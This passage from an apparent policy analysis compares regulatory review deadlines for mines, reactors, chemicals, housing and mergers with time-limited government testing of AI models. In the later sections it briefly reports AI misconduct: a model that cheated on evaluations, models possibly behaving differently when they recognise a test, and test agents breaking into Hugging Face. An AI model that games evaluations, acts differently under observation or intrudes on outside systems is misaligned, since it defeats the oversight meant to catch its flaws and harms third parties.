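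Officials had done much of the work before those 28 days began. The Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement's *Black Butte Coal Company Federal Coal Lease WYW-6266 Mining Plan Modification* (2025) lists a 2017 environmental assessment, a 2021 state permit and a 2022 finding on historic sites. The company asked to use the emergency procedure on 12 May 2025, and the department agreed on 8 August. The 28-day review began four days later, so the decision came 120 days after the request.

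Interior used similar emergency powers in June 2025 to approve the expansion of Signal Peak, a coal mine in Montana, after years of litigation and court-ordered reviews, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Expansion Speeds Up As Federal Regulators Accelerate Black Butte Mine Expansion* (2025).

These three mines are good evidence that an agency can write up a familiar project in a few weeks, but weak evidence that it could study an unfamiliar site that quickly, since some wildlife surveys have to wait for the right season. Similarly, testers can finish an AI review in 30 days if they already have suitable tests and know the previous model well, but they will struggle with a model that can do something new.

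It is too early to tell whether the fast reviews missed serious problems. Soraghan found in March 2026 that predictions of chaos had not come true, partly because the Supreme Court had narrowed what NEPA requires agencies to study. Boling said that public comments alert agencies to problems they have overlooked, and warned that without them agencies would be "flying blind in court". Environmental groups sued in December 2025 over Interior's wider cuts to public participation, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case, *Center For Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of the Interior*, as ongoing.

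An earlier review can also mislead if the project has changed. Interior Department officials approved a data center in Nevada using a review they had completed for a solar plant. An Interior appeals board put the approval on hold because opponents were likely to show that relying on the old review broke the law, according to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*. AI testers run a similar risk when they apply results from an older model to a new one.

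### The 18-month limit for nuclear reactors

Nuclear licensing is the closest parallel to AI review, because the regulator has to judge whether a complex machine is safe enough to operate. On 23 May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, to set binding deadlines. Its earlier timetables were not binding. The order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), allows at most 18 months for a final decision on building and operating a new reactor, and a year for a decision on whether an existing reactor may keep running.

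Trump argued that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from remote risks without considering the drawbacks of having fewer reactors. Other energy sources also do harm, for instance through pollution. His order notes that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the shortage was the regulator's fault, since companies may also abandon reactors because they cost too much.

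The order makes it harder to hide work before the clock starts. The 18 months run from "the first required step in the regulatory process", which leaves out only voluntary preparation. The clock may stop only if the applicant fails to do its part. A fixed deadline does the most harm when NRC staff discover an unexpected safety problem that is nobody's fault, because they still have to solve it within the original period.

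The order enforces the deadline by capping the hourly fees the NRC can collect from applicants for each review. Once a review reaches the cap, the NRC has to pay for any further work itself. This removes any temptation to prolong a review for the fees, but it also gives managers a reason to stop asking questions once it reaches the cap. The order doesn't grant a licence automatically if the NRC is late.

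When Congress set deadlines for drug reviews in 1992, it also provided for more staff. Trump's order tells the NRC to cut staff overall, although the teams that license new reactors may grow. The order also reduces the committee of outside experts that advises on reactor safety to the legal minimum, and tells the committee to concentrate on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". Drug reviewers also consulted outside experts less often after their deadlines took effect. Consulting an expert committee takes time, but the committee may notice a problem that the regulator's staff missed.

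Some of the order's other measures could save time with less risk. If the Defense or Energy Department has tested a reactor design and shown that it works safely, the NRC must look only at risks from new uses. Governments could share AI test results in the same way if the earlier tests were thorough and the developer had not changed the model since. The order also asks for standard applications for small reactors that companies plan to build in large numbers.

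The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. An application filed under rules completed on that date would reach its 18-month limit in May 2028, so the new deadline won't be fully tested for some time.

Even then, it will be hard to tell whether the faster reviews were good enough. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that a decline in the quality of licensing might go unnoticed for decades. A dangerous flaw in an AI model with millions of users could be discovered within weeks. The harm would happen sooner, but reviewers would also learn sooner that they had needed more time.

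## What happens when silence counts as approval?

Deemed approval gives a reviewer a strong reason to act before the deadline, but the reviewer can act without finishing the review. American officials have done so by calling applications incomplete, ordering further studies and asking applicants to withdraw and refile. Requiring a formal decision instead can lead to long delays. Since 2016 American companies have needed a formal finding before they can make a new chemical, and most findings up to 2022 took more than twice the 90 days the law allows.

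### Who bears the cost of inaction

Under an ordinary permit rule, the applicant needs an official's approval. If the official does nothing, the applicant has to keep waiting, complain or sue. Under deemed approval, the application is approved unless the official finds a reason to refuse it before the deadline.

Counting silence as approval works well when an official has had enough time but neglected the file. But an official who still has a serious doubt on the last day may refuse approval just to keep control of the case, without having judged the project to be bad.

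Refusing approval to get more time can still be reasonable if a flaw is likely enough. In the earlier made-up example, a missed flaw does as much harm as 500 days of delay. Suppose that a 30-day limit runs out and that refusing would give the testers another 21 working days, with a 65% chance of finding a flaw if there is one. If the chance of a flaw is still 13%, the second review averts harm equal to 42 days of delay (0.13 × 0.65 × 500), twice the delay it adds. If the chance has fallen to 3.7%, the second review averts only 12 days' worth, so the testers should allow the release. An official who expects blame for a missed flaw but none for delay would refuse in both cases.

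### Housing permits in California

California's Permit Streamlining Act sets deadlines for local decisions on building projects, and a project counts as approved if the city misses them. Much of the argument is about when the deadline starts. A city has 30 calendar days to tell a developer whether an application is complete, and if it doesn't respond, the application counts as complete, according to *Portions of the Permit Streamlining Act* (2026), a fact sheet from the state housing department (HCD). The city may ask only for items on its published checklist, and in later rounds it can't ask for anything it left out of the first.

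Cities have still tested these limits. In 2023 the department told Berkeley that the 30 days include days when City Hall is closed. In 2024 it told Beverly Hills not to call an application incomplete for lacking a zoning request that the city's checklist didn't mention.

A missed deadline may also fail to settle whether a project is approved. In 2024 the developer Kalonymus proposed a 23-storey tower in a part of San Diego where new buildings are limited to 30 feet. Around December 2025 its lawyers argued that the tower counted as approved because the city had missed a state deadline. Officials replied that the plans had been incomplete or incorrect and that the developer had changed them in every round, the Times of San Diego reported. Nearly a year later the city was still expecting new plans, according to Hargrove (2026), in *YIMBY Democrats Push City to Build 23-Story ‘Tower’ in Pacific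 Beach*. Both sides may have a point, since each change to the plans gives the city something new to check.

Cities can also delay the start of the main deadline, the time limit for approving a project. That limit runs from the end of the project's environmental review, and the state's environmental law has no enforceable deadline for finishing that review, as the legal blog CEQA Developments explains.

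In October 2021 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors took advantage of this gap. A developer wanted to build nearly 500 homes on a car park at 469 Stevenson Street, and the planning commission had found that the project met every requirement. State housing law made outright refusal difficult. According to *When Super-Statutes Collide* (Elmendorf and Duncheon, 2022), the supervisors therefore voted for more environmental study while making clear that they wanted to kill the project. SPUR (2022), a San Francisco think tank, reported that a court found the city had broken neither the housing law nor the Permit Streamlining Act. Under the court's reading of the housing law, a city can't formally refuse a project until it has finished the environmental review.

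In 2025 California's AB 130 exempted many urban housing projects from this kind of study, which closes part of the gap. The law also made deemed approval easier to get. Previously, a developer had to warn a city that had missed its deadline, and the city then had 60 more days to decide. Approval is now automatic, according to *AB 130 and Coastal Commission Appeals When Projects Are Deemed Approved* (Huckelbridge, 2025). Dropping the warning saves up to two months but probably means more accidental approvals, because the warning gave officials a chance to act on a forgotten application.

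Huckelbridge, who runs the state's Coastal Commission, reminded cities that opponents can still appeal some coastal permits to the commission. The Act's deadlines don't apply to those appeals, so a developer could get a permit through the city's silence and then lose it on appeal.

Courts have upheld permits granted by default. Golub (2021) reported that a California appeal court confirmed in 2021 that a group of homeowners had obtained theirs this way. But permit holders may have to defend their permits in court. In February 2025 opponents of a project in Santa Barbara sued to establish that it had not been approved by default when a deadline was missed, and the Santa Barbara Superior Court rejected their case in a tentative ruling.

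### Changes to cell towers

Deemed approval causes less trouble when the reviewer has a narrow question to answer. Under a 2012 federal law, a local government "may not deny, and shall approve" a change to an existing cell tower that doesn't substantially alter its dimensions, according to the FCC, the federal communications regulator. If it hasn't decided within 60 days, the law treats the request as granted. The 60-day clock can pause, for instance while the applicant supplies missing documents.

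The FCC also limits what officials may ask for. They can require documents that help show whether the change qualifies, but can't make a company prove that it needs the equipment or justify the business decision.

Even so, towns and companies could argue about when a request had been "submitted". A town that required several preliminary meetings might say the 60 days had not begun. In 2020 the FCC ruled that the period starts once the applicant has taken the first step in the local process and shown in writing that the change qualifies.

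A wrong approval here usually means an ugly or oversized antenna on a tower that already exists. Officials can check compliance with most of the rule using a drawing and a tape measure, though the FCC has had to reconsider which of the features that disguise a tower count as "concealment elements". AI testers have a much broader question to answer, and their results often raise further questions. If a rule limited them to requesting what was on the first list, they couldn't follow up on what they found.

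### Withdraw and refile

For years, states and applicants got around the one-year limit on water quality certification under section 401 of the Clean Water Act by having the applicant withdraw and refile its request.

The best-known case concerns dams on the Klamath River. The power company PacifiCorp asked California and Oregon for certification in 2006. Under a 2010 agreement with the two states and others, each year it withdrew and resubmitted the request in the same one-page letter so that the states would keep their power to object. The delay gave the parties time to arrange the removal of some of the dams, but the Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had not signed the agreement and went to court.

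The D.C. Circuit's *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019) ended the arrangement. The court held that the yearly letters were not new requests, so both states had lost their authority to rule on the application. The application had been complete and ready for review for more than a decade. The court did not decide what would happen if an applicant withdrew a request and submitted a truly different one.

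Such delays were common. When the parties wrote their briefs, 27 of the 43 licence applications before the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) were waiting for a state's certificate, four of them for more than ten years. Some of the 27 may have been waiting for less than a year, so the total may include applicants that had not withdrawn and refiled their requests to the state.

An applicant might agree to refile because a state that runs out of time can otherwise refuse the request "without prejudice", which leaves the applicant free to apply again. Refiling voluntarily takes about the same time but avoids a refusal on the record.

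After the ruling, FERC examined similar arrangements. One order, FERC (2019), quotes emails in which California officials asked an applicant in Placer County to withdraw and resubmit. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Holds that California Waived Clean Water Act Authority* (2019), FERC decided that the state had lost its authority by taking an active part in yearly refilings since 2012. FERC reached the same conclusion in other cases but later began to recognise exceptions, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC's Clean Water Act Section 401 Waiver Analysis Continues to Evolve* (2021) describes. In 2022 a federal appeals court overturned several of FERC's findings against California because the evidence didn't show that the state had arranged the refilings with the applicants. Because these cases depend so much on proof of coordination, officials who want more time now have a reason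 to put less in writing.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

American chemical law has used both defaults, with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as the reviewer each time. Before 2016, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying EPA, unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. EPA made a formal finding on only about 20% of submissions, according to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

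EPA may still have reviewed the other 80%, since staff could read a notice, see no problem and let the time run out. But they often had little test data to review, because companies generally did not have to test a chemical before notifying the agency, and most didn't. In 2005 GAO concluded that the reviews gave only "limited assurance" of finding the risks before a chemical went on sale.

In 2016 Congress reversed the default. A company now can't start production until EPA has made a formal finding on the chemical's risks and taken any protective steps the finding requires. If EPA is late, the company gets its fee back but still has to wait.

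EPA has usually been late. It completed 1,163 of these reviews between 2017 and 2022, and typically finished fewer than 10% of them within 90 days. The National Law Review, citing GAO, reported that the share that took 181 days or more ranged from 53% to 90%. The law lets EPA extend a review by up to 90 days if it publishes its reasons, which a company can challenge in court. EPA told GAO that it had used this power only once, because of a government shutdown. A reviewer that keeps its power after missing a deadline has little reason to extend it.

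The delays have causes besides the new default. EPA went from making findings on about a fifth of submissions to making them on all, while its budget requests for chemical work stayed roughly level for six years. Companies also cause some delays, because information they send during a review can force EPA staff to redo part of the risk assessment.

Delays can harm safety as well as business. In GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), 16 of the 19 manufacturers interviewed reported delays. Eleven said the review process had harmed their relations with customers, and six said it gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. If the existing chemical is more toxic, a slow review of its replacement keeps people exposed to it longer. The 19 companies were not a representative sample, though, and GAO didn't check all their claims.

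The American Chemistry Council, an industry lobby group, counts 453 new chemicals under review, of which 416 are past the 90-day limit and 307 have waited more than a year. A count of pending cases exaggerates the typical delay because quick reviews soon drop out of it, but 307 chemicals is still a large backlog for a programme that received 192 new notices in the 2024 fiscal year. These figures don't show whether the chemicals that reached the market after 2016 were safer.

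### Mergers

In American merger review, a deal can go ahead if regulators stay silent, but regulators can still challenge it later. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then normally wait 30 days. If neither agency objects or asks for more information, the companies may complete the deal. If an agency makes a "second request" for information, they have to wait until 30 days after both companies have complied.

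The agencies make second requests in fewer than one in 20 reported deals, so nearly all mergers go through without a full investigation. Most of them probably pose no threat to competition, and a short look is enough to see that.

In merger review, the buyer can legally withdraw its notice and refile within two business days without paying a second fee, which gives the agency another 30 days. Companies often offer this hoping to avoid a second request, which can take many months to answer. The rules allow only one free refiling, so the tactic usually adds a month, compared with the decade it added on the Klamath.

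In 2021 the FTC had more merger filings than it could investigate in time. It began sending letters to some companies as their waiting periods ran out, warning that it was still investigating and that they would merge at their own risk. The law already let the FTC sue after a merger, so the letters didn't change anyone's rights, but they made it harder for a company to treat silence as clearance. Suing after a merger is a weaker remedy than suing before it, because it is hard to separate companies that have combined their staff and factories.

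### Silence as consent in Europe

Italy uses deemed approval more widely than the United States does, but exempts fields such as the environment, public health and public safety. Under the EU's 2023 renewable energy law, some intermediate steps for projects in areas set aside for fast permitting count as approved if the authority doesn't reply, but the final decision has to be explicit. For small solar installations, a month without a reply can be enough to grant the whole permit.

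There are few good measurements of how rules that treat silence as approval have affected speed or safety. The rules are better evidence of what legislators think is safe to approve by default, and advanced AI models would fit poorly in that category.

### How common each response is

Nobody has counted these responses across different fields. The table gives the best available evidence on each.

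| Response | Evidence on how often it happens |
|---|---|
| Protective refusal | No count. A refusal made to gain time looks much like any other refusal. |
| Repeated requests for information or study | Individual disputes in California, and a series of laws and official letters meant to stop them. The two sides often disagree about whether a request was justified. |
| Negotiated restart | Well documented in letters, emails and one formal agreement. At most 27 of 43 pending dam licences at one point. |
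| Unexamined approval | At most about 80% of new chemicals before 2016 and over 95% of reported mergers. Staff looked at many of these and found nothing wrong. |

Negotiated restarts may look more common than protective refusals only because they leave a better paper trail.

### The case for deemed approval

The rule is easiest to defend when an agency isn't using its time. PacifiCorp's request was complete for more than a decade without a decision, and further study of the river doesn't explain the delay. In such a case, threatening to take away the agency's power to decide is a fair way to get a decision.

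Deemed approval can also prevent "hold-up", in which someone with the power to delay a project uses that power to extract a concession. Before the vote on Stevenson Street, an activist with political influence had pressed the developer to donate part of the site to the city. A developer with a loan to repay may give in to such a demand even if it would win in court. Elmendorf and Duncheon add that developers rarely sue a city where they hope to build again. Automatic approval lets them avoid a lawsuit, at least if the city accepts that the deadline has passed.

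The same reasoning applies to bribery. An official who can leave a file untouched for years can demand a bribe to open it. With deemed approval, applicants only have to wait for the deadline, so they have much less reason to pay one. But corrupt officials could still take money to declare an application complete, or to let a bad project through by doing nothing, without having to sign an improper permit.

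### When an AI review runs out of time

When the review period ends under Executive Order 14409 or Warner's two bills, the developer can go ahead, so the effect on the public is much the same as deemed approval. But the testers can't gain time with a protective refusal, because they have no power to refuse a model.

Under S.5061, Warner's 21-day bill, officials could argue that the 21 days had not begun because the developer had not yet handed over everything needed to run the model. The threat of a daily fine would give them some leverage. Under the voluntary order, a developer could ignore the same complaint.

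Testers are more likely to ask for extra days, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. PacifiCorp had reason to agree to delays because the states could have refused its request. An AI developer has less reason to agree, though it may prefer another week of testing to an abrupt order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market.

If the developer says no, it can release a model that the government has only partly examined. Customers may assume that a model that spent 30 days with government testers is safe. Testers could correct that impression by publishing a notice, like the FTC's letters, that lists the tests they hadn't finished. But a detailed public notice might show attackers where to look, so the testers would probably have to give the specifics only to the developer.

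Officials would have more ways to gain time if Congress let them block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, for example, the Secretary of Commerce can't replace a lapsed provisional order with another on the same facts. Officials running out of time would therefore have a strong reason to look for new facts, which an updated version of the model might supply.

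## How does the risk of a lawsuit change a review?

Fear of lawsuits leads American agencies to study more topics and write longer documents, but there is little evidence that the extra pages improve their decisions. Agencies win most of the cases that judges decide, so the main burden of a lawsuit is often the delay. AI testers in the United States face little of this pressure because they don't approve or reject models. They would face more if Congress let the government block a model. Proposals to allow this differ on whether the government or the developer would have to go to court.

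### Three kinds of lawsuit

If opponents are likely to challenge an approval, the official reviewing the project has a reason to study everything they might complain about and to keep a record of it. An official who expects the applicant to challenge a refusal needs strong evidence before saying no, and may approve a doubtful project because that evidence isn't ready. Either side may also sue over a late decision, which encourages officials to finish quickly and to deal first with the people most likely to sue.

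An agency that reduces the risk of one lawsuit can increase the risk of another. If it adds a year of study to satisfy opponents, for example, the applicant may sue over the delay.

### How often opponents sue, and how often they win

Most of the evidence comes from lawsuits over approvals under NEPA, the American environmental review law. Depending on which NEPA decisions you count, people sue over one in 450 or more than one in four.

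*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) got the lower figure by comparing about 115 lawsuits a year with roughly 51,000 decisions, nearly all of them exemptions for minor actions. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) looked only at large projects that needed a full environmental impact statement, and found lawsuits against 100 of 355 (28%). The higher figure is the better guide to AI review because governments want to review a few powerful models, not thousands of routine products.

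The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants to change NEPA, has also counted cases. Its report *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covers appeals, and its 2025 follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover*, adds cases from the lower courts.

| Study | Sample | Results for agencies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | 1,499 lawsuits, 2001–2013 | Won 63%, lost 19%; the rest had neutral outcomes, such as settlements | Median of 23 months, taken from another study |
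| Bennon and Wilson | 355 large projects, 2010–2018 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Breakthrough Institute, appeals | 387 appeals, 2013–2022 | Won about 80% | Average of 4.2 years from the review document to the end of the appeal |
| Breakthrough Institute, all courts | More than 1,400 cases | Judges found a flaw and ordered a remedy in 26% of rulings | Median of 19 months in court |

The 4.2-year figure overstates the time a typical lawsuit adds. Many cases end without an appeal, as Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* points out, and the count starts when the agency publishes its review, before anyone has sued.

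The win rates don't show that most lawsuits are frivolous, either. The legal scholar Eric Biber argues in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) that success rates alone reveal very little about the merits of the cases. For example, an opponent with a strong case may get a settlement before a judge rules on it.

Even a justified lawsuit can take years. In 2013 an environmental group sued the US Forest Service over a plan to reduce wildfire risk on about 7,000 acres in California. Three and a half years later, in 2017, a judge found that the agency had not looked closely enough at the plan's effects on the northern spotted owl. The agency corrected its study within about a year, and the group lost its appeal in 2019. Before the work could begin in earnest, the largest fire in California's history burned the whole site. The Breakthrough Institute cites the case as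 a warning about delay, though it accepts that nobody can know how much the planned work would have helped.

### Would a slower review avoid the lawsuit?

Ruple and Race warn that a faster review may save no time if it leads to more lawsuits. Across eight agencies, shorter reviews go with more lawsuits, but the pattern is weak enough to be due to chance. The Forest Service typically takes 2.9 years to prepare an impact statement and is sued more often than most agencies. The Federal Highway Administration takes 6.9 years, and its share of lawsuits is 0.3 times its share of statements. The Fish and Wildlife Service is an exception, since it takes longer than most agencies but has the highest ratio, 1.8.

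Bennon and Wilson found a similar contrast between types of project. Solar projects averaged 2.4 years in review and 64% went to court, while new highways averaged 9.6 years and 26% did. They suggest that private investors, who pay for most energy projects, would rather risk a lawsuit than keep revising a study while their money is tied up, and that public highway agencies have less to lose by waiting.

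The quick route was much faster even with the lawsuits. If each lawsuit delayed its project by 19 months, the average for solar would rise from 2.4 years to about 3.4, and the average for new highways from 9.6 to about 10. Solar farms are simpler than highways, so we can't use this comparison to measure how much time the investors' approach saved. But the risk of a lawsuit alone would rarely justify years of extra review.

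AI developers are in much the same position as the private investors, since they lose sales while they wait. Unless a judge issues an emergency order at the start, they also have less to fear from a slow court, because a 19-month case could end after the model is no longer in use.

### Do longer documents help?

Agencies write long impact statements partly to protect themselves in court, which specialists call "litigation proofing". Bennon and Wilson explain that judges have usually deferred to an agency's conclusions but have been much less forgiving when the agency left out a topic. Opponents therefore look for an effect or an alternative that officials haven't studied, so officials try to study everything. In the summer of 1971, soon after NEPA took effect, state highway departments drafted 423 statements, most of which had fewer than 15 pages and only six of which had more than 85.

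Some direct evidence suggests that lawsuits influence where officials put their effort. Bennon and Wilson cite an old study of the Army Corps of Engineers, which found that officials put more than twice as much effort into statements for controversial projects as into others. Corps districts that had already faced NEPA lawsuits also put in more effort than average. In a 2010 survey, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above a project's likely environmental effects when deciding whether it needed a full statement. Controversy can be a sign of real harm, but it can also reflect the quality of the neighbours' legal representation.

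It is much less clear that longer documents help agencies win in court. Ruple and Race found that when judges ruled on whether a review was adequate, agencies won 58% of cases about full impact statements, 62% about shorter assessments and 68% about exemptions. Agencies won least often with the longest documents, but those cover the most harmful projects, and the differences may be due to chance.

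Nobody has measured whether the extra length leads to better decisions. Biber notes that the threat of a lawsuit may improve projects that never reach court, because an agency that has to study a harm may find a way to reduce it. But officials who must cover every possible topic have less time for the most serious ones.

AI testers would face the same choice if outsiders could sue over an incomplete review. They might run dozens of quick benchmarks, so that nobody could accuse them of leaving anything out, and give up the three weeks they needed to investigate one worrying result. This would do more harm in a shorter review period.

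### The Supreme Court's change of course

In May 2025 the Supreme Court gave agencies less reason to write so much. The case, Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, concerned a railway that would carry oil out of Utah. The federal railway regulator had acknowledged that the line might lead to more drilling and refining, but had not studied those effects in detail, so an appeal court cancelled its approval of the line. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 (Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*).

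Judges must now give "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail, if those choices are reasonable and the agency explains them. An agency may also leave out the effects of separate projects that it doesn't control. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the majority opinion, which five justices joined, urged agencies to stop producing such long statements. Even when a judge finds a flaw, the approval can sometimes stand while the agency corrects the flaw, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

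Lower courts have followed the ruling closely. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, describe a pipeline case in which the judges accepted the agency's analysis even though they thought part of it could perhaps have been clearer. In another case, a western appeals court that has often been open to environmental challenges held that agencies need not "compose the Aeneid".

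Agencies also seem to be winning more often. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner found in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* that agencies fully won 71% of the year's appeals, and 92% of those that came after the Supreme Court's ruling. Their figures imply a rate of about 58% before the ruling. There were only about a dozen later cases, though, and a different mix of judges could account for some of the change. Adelman and Glicksman found in an earlier study that the strictness of NEPA rulings depended on the judges' party and which president was in power.

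Shorter reviews could be better or worse. An agency might cut padding it had added only to satisfy a judge, or it might drop a hard question because no court will now insist on an answer. It will take years to find out, since few of the reviews that agencies began after the ruling have been through the courts.

Congress may reduce the risk of lawsuits further. On 20 November 2026 the Senate passed a large permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, and sent it to the House, according to headlines collected in More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*. *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* (Jones, 2026) reports that supporters say long reviews hold up energy and mining projects, while critics fear less scrutiny of environmental harm. Under the bill, a project's opponents would have 150 days instead of six years to sue over a NEPA review, and their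 cases would go straight to an appeals court.

David Bookbinder, a fierce critic of the bill, thinks the shorter limit matters less than it seems. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), he argues that anyone who took part in the review can decide within 150 days whether to sue. Data from the Breakthrough Institute support his argument, since the first lawsuit typically came less than six months after approval. Skipping the lower court would probably save more time than the new limit.

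### What a court can do about a missed deadline

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, a judge can usually respond to lateness only by ordering the agency to take the action it has "unreasonably delayed".

Under the 2023 changes to NEPA, only a project's sponsor can ask a court to set a new deadline for the review. That deadline can be no more than 90 days away, unless the agency needs longer to comply with the law. Opponents who want a more careful review have to wait for the decision and then challenge it. Under some other laws, a late reviewer can lose its say altogether, as California and Oregon did over the Klamath dams.

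A late agency therefore risks an order to finish within 90 days, while an agency that publishes a thin review risks a lawsuit lasting a year and a half or more. Before Seven County, this gave cautious officials good reason to be late. A thin review is now more likely to survive in court, so officials should be more willing to publish one on time. The Senate bill would make them more willing still, because it would also set strict, enforceable deadlines inside the agencies, according to Bookbinder.

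### Who would have to go to court over an AI model

Nobody can enforce Executive Order 14409 in court, so a developer can't use it to sue over a review that took all 30 days, and a safety group can't use it to sue over one that stopped after three. This leaves the testers free to concentrate on their most worrying result, but it also means that nobody outside the government can make them explain a careless review.

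A draft bill from Anthropic would require the government to prove its case to a judge if it wanted to block a model. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, after the company had been showing it to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

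Much of the evidence would come from independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each company and its models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

Safety advocates reacted angrily. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the House's FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Changing only that part would not change the test for blocking a model.

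The draft also requires more of the government than Anthropic's policy paper from June, which defined a catastrophic risk as one that was "foreseeable and material" and did not require it to be imminent (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company wanted governments to be able to block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". A spokesperson said the bill represented the same proposals. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon after a year's work might pose a significant risk that is not imminent.

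Requiring a judge's agreement has an advantage. In the Fable 5 case, for example, a judge could have tested the government's reasons before customers lost access.

The Senate negotiators' draft would probably leave it to the developer to go to court. Stan reported in September that a company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. Developers would also have a "duty of care" requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

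The FRONTIER Act also uses the word "imminent", but its emergency orders would take effect before any hearing. This timing matters as much as the wording, because a government that can act first keeps a model off the market during the dispute, whether the model is dangerous or harmless. If the government has to win in court first, the model stays available until the judge rules.

The two approaches also differ in how closely a judge would examine the testers' work. Courts usually defer to an agency defending its own technical decision, as they now do under NEPA. A government that must prove its case from the start can't expect the same deference. The same test results could therefore be enough to uphold an order under the Senate draft but not to obtain one under Anthropic's.

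### Evidence from a short review

A few weeks of testing may not produce evidence that would persuade a judge. METR couldn't measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities reliably because the model cheated so often. A developer's lawyer would need little more than that finding to argue that nobody knew how capable the model was.

The developer could also dispute what the model's behaviour shows. If the model did something dangerous during a test, the developer could say that it acted that way only because it recognised the test. Testers would need further experiments to answer that, and they might not have time to run them.

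Some evidence would be awkward to use in court, because the government might have to choose between revealing the NSA's classified methods and leaving out its best results.

A judge may also want more certainty than a sensible safety decision requires. In the earlier made-up example, more testing could be worthwhile even when the chance of a flaw was only 5%. If a judge wanted proof that the flaw probably existed, the government would need evidence that put the chance above 50%. A judge might accept a small chance of terrible harm as a "risk", but the word "imminent" makes that harder.

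A short review would do less damage if the government could use early evidence to get a temporary court order blocking the release while testing continued. Without that option, if testers needed two more weeks to confirm a suspicion, the government would have to bring a weak case or let the release go ahead.

### Lawsuits after the harm

Courts can also hold a developer responsible after something goes wrong. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI because agents the company was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The attack happened during a test, so a review tied to the model's release might have come too late to prevent it.

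The government's review deadline doesn't limit a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. Lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees for months, and they know what harm they are looking for. The risk of being sued gives a developer a reason to keep testing after the government's time has run out. Some politicians want to strengthen that incentive. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

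Liability can't replace a review. It comes after the harm, and a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Victims also have to trace the harm to a particular model. Fear of lawsuits can also make developers more guarded about what they put in writing.

### Should passing a review protect the developer?

Developers might accept longer reviews if passing one protected them from later lawsuits. American law already protects some makers of medical products this way. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has been through the FDA's full approval process, on which the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours per device. In 1996, the Court had refused similar protection to makers of devices that used a quicker route, which took about 20 hours. Both rulings relied on the wording of the law on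 devices, but also on the fact that the quicker route did not really examine safety.

The makers of brand-name drugs get less protection, even though their drugs go through long reviews. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), the Supreme Court let a musician who had lost an arm after an injection sue the drug's maker over its FDA-approved warnings. The company knew more about its product than the agency did and could have strengthened the label itself. AI developers also know more about their models than testers do and can change them after release.

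Full protection from lawsuits would be hard to justify after a short AI review. In the made-up example, testers miss about a third of flawed models even in 30 days. If every model that passed were immune, the people harmed by those flaws would have no claim, and the developer would have less reason to look for flaws itself.

A narrower rule could keep some of the benefit. A court could treat a good review as evidence that the developer was careful, but only for the risks the testers examined and only if the developer gave them what they asked for. Developers would then have a legal reason to offer testers more time and better access. Under the current American system, they may get little legal credit for either, because the testers don't certify that a model is safe.

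## Do deadlines give developers more influence over their reviewers?

A deadline can give a developer more influence over its reviewers, but mostly when the reviewers are also short of staff or need something from the developer. The clearest evidence comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), where managers under pressure to clear late cases retaliated against scientists who disagreed with them about the risks of new chemicals. But without a time limit, officials can hurry one company's product and hold up another's. The rules for reviewing AI models in the United States are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether either problem has arisen there.

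A deadline could lead to capture in four ways. Reviewers short of time may rely on the applicant's own analysis. An agency may depend on fees that it keeps only if it works fast. Managers may press their staff to close cases. An outside evaluator that wants access to the developer's next model may review the current one less strictly.

### Relying on the developer

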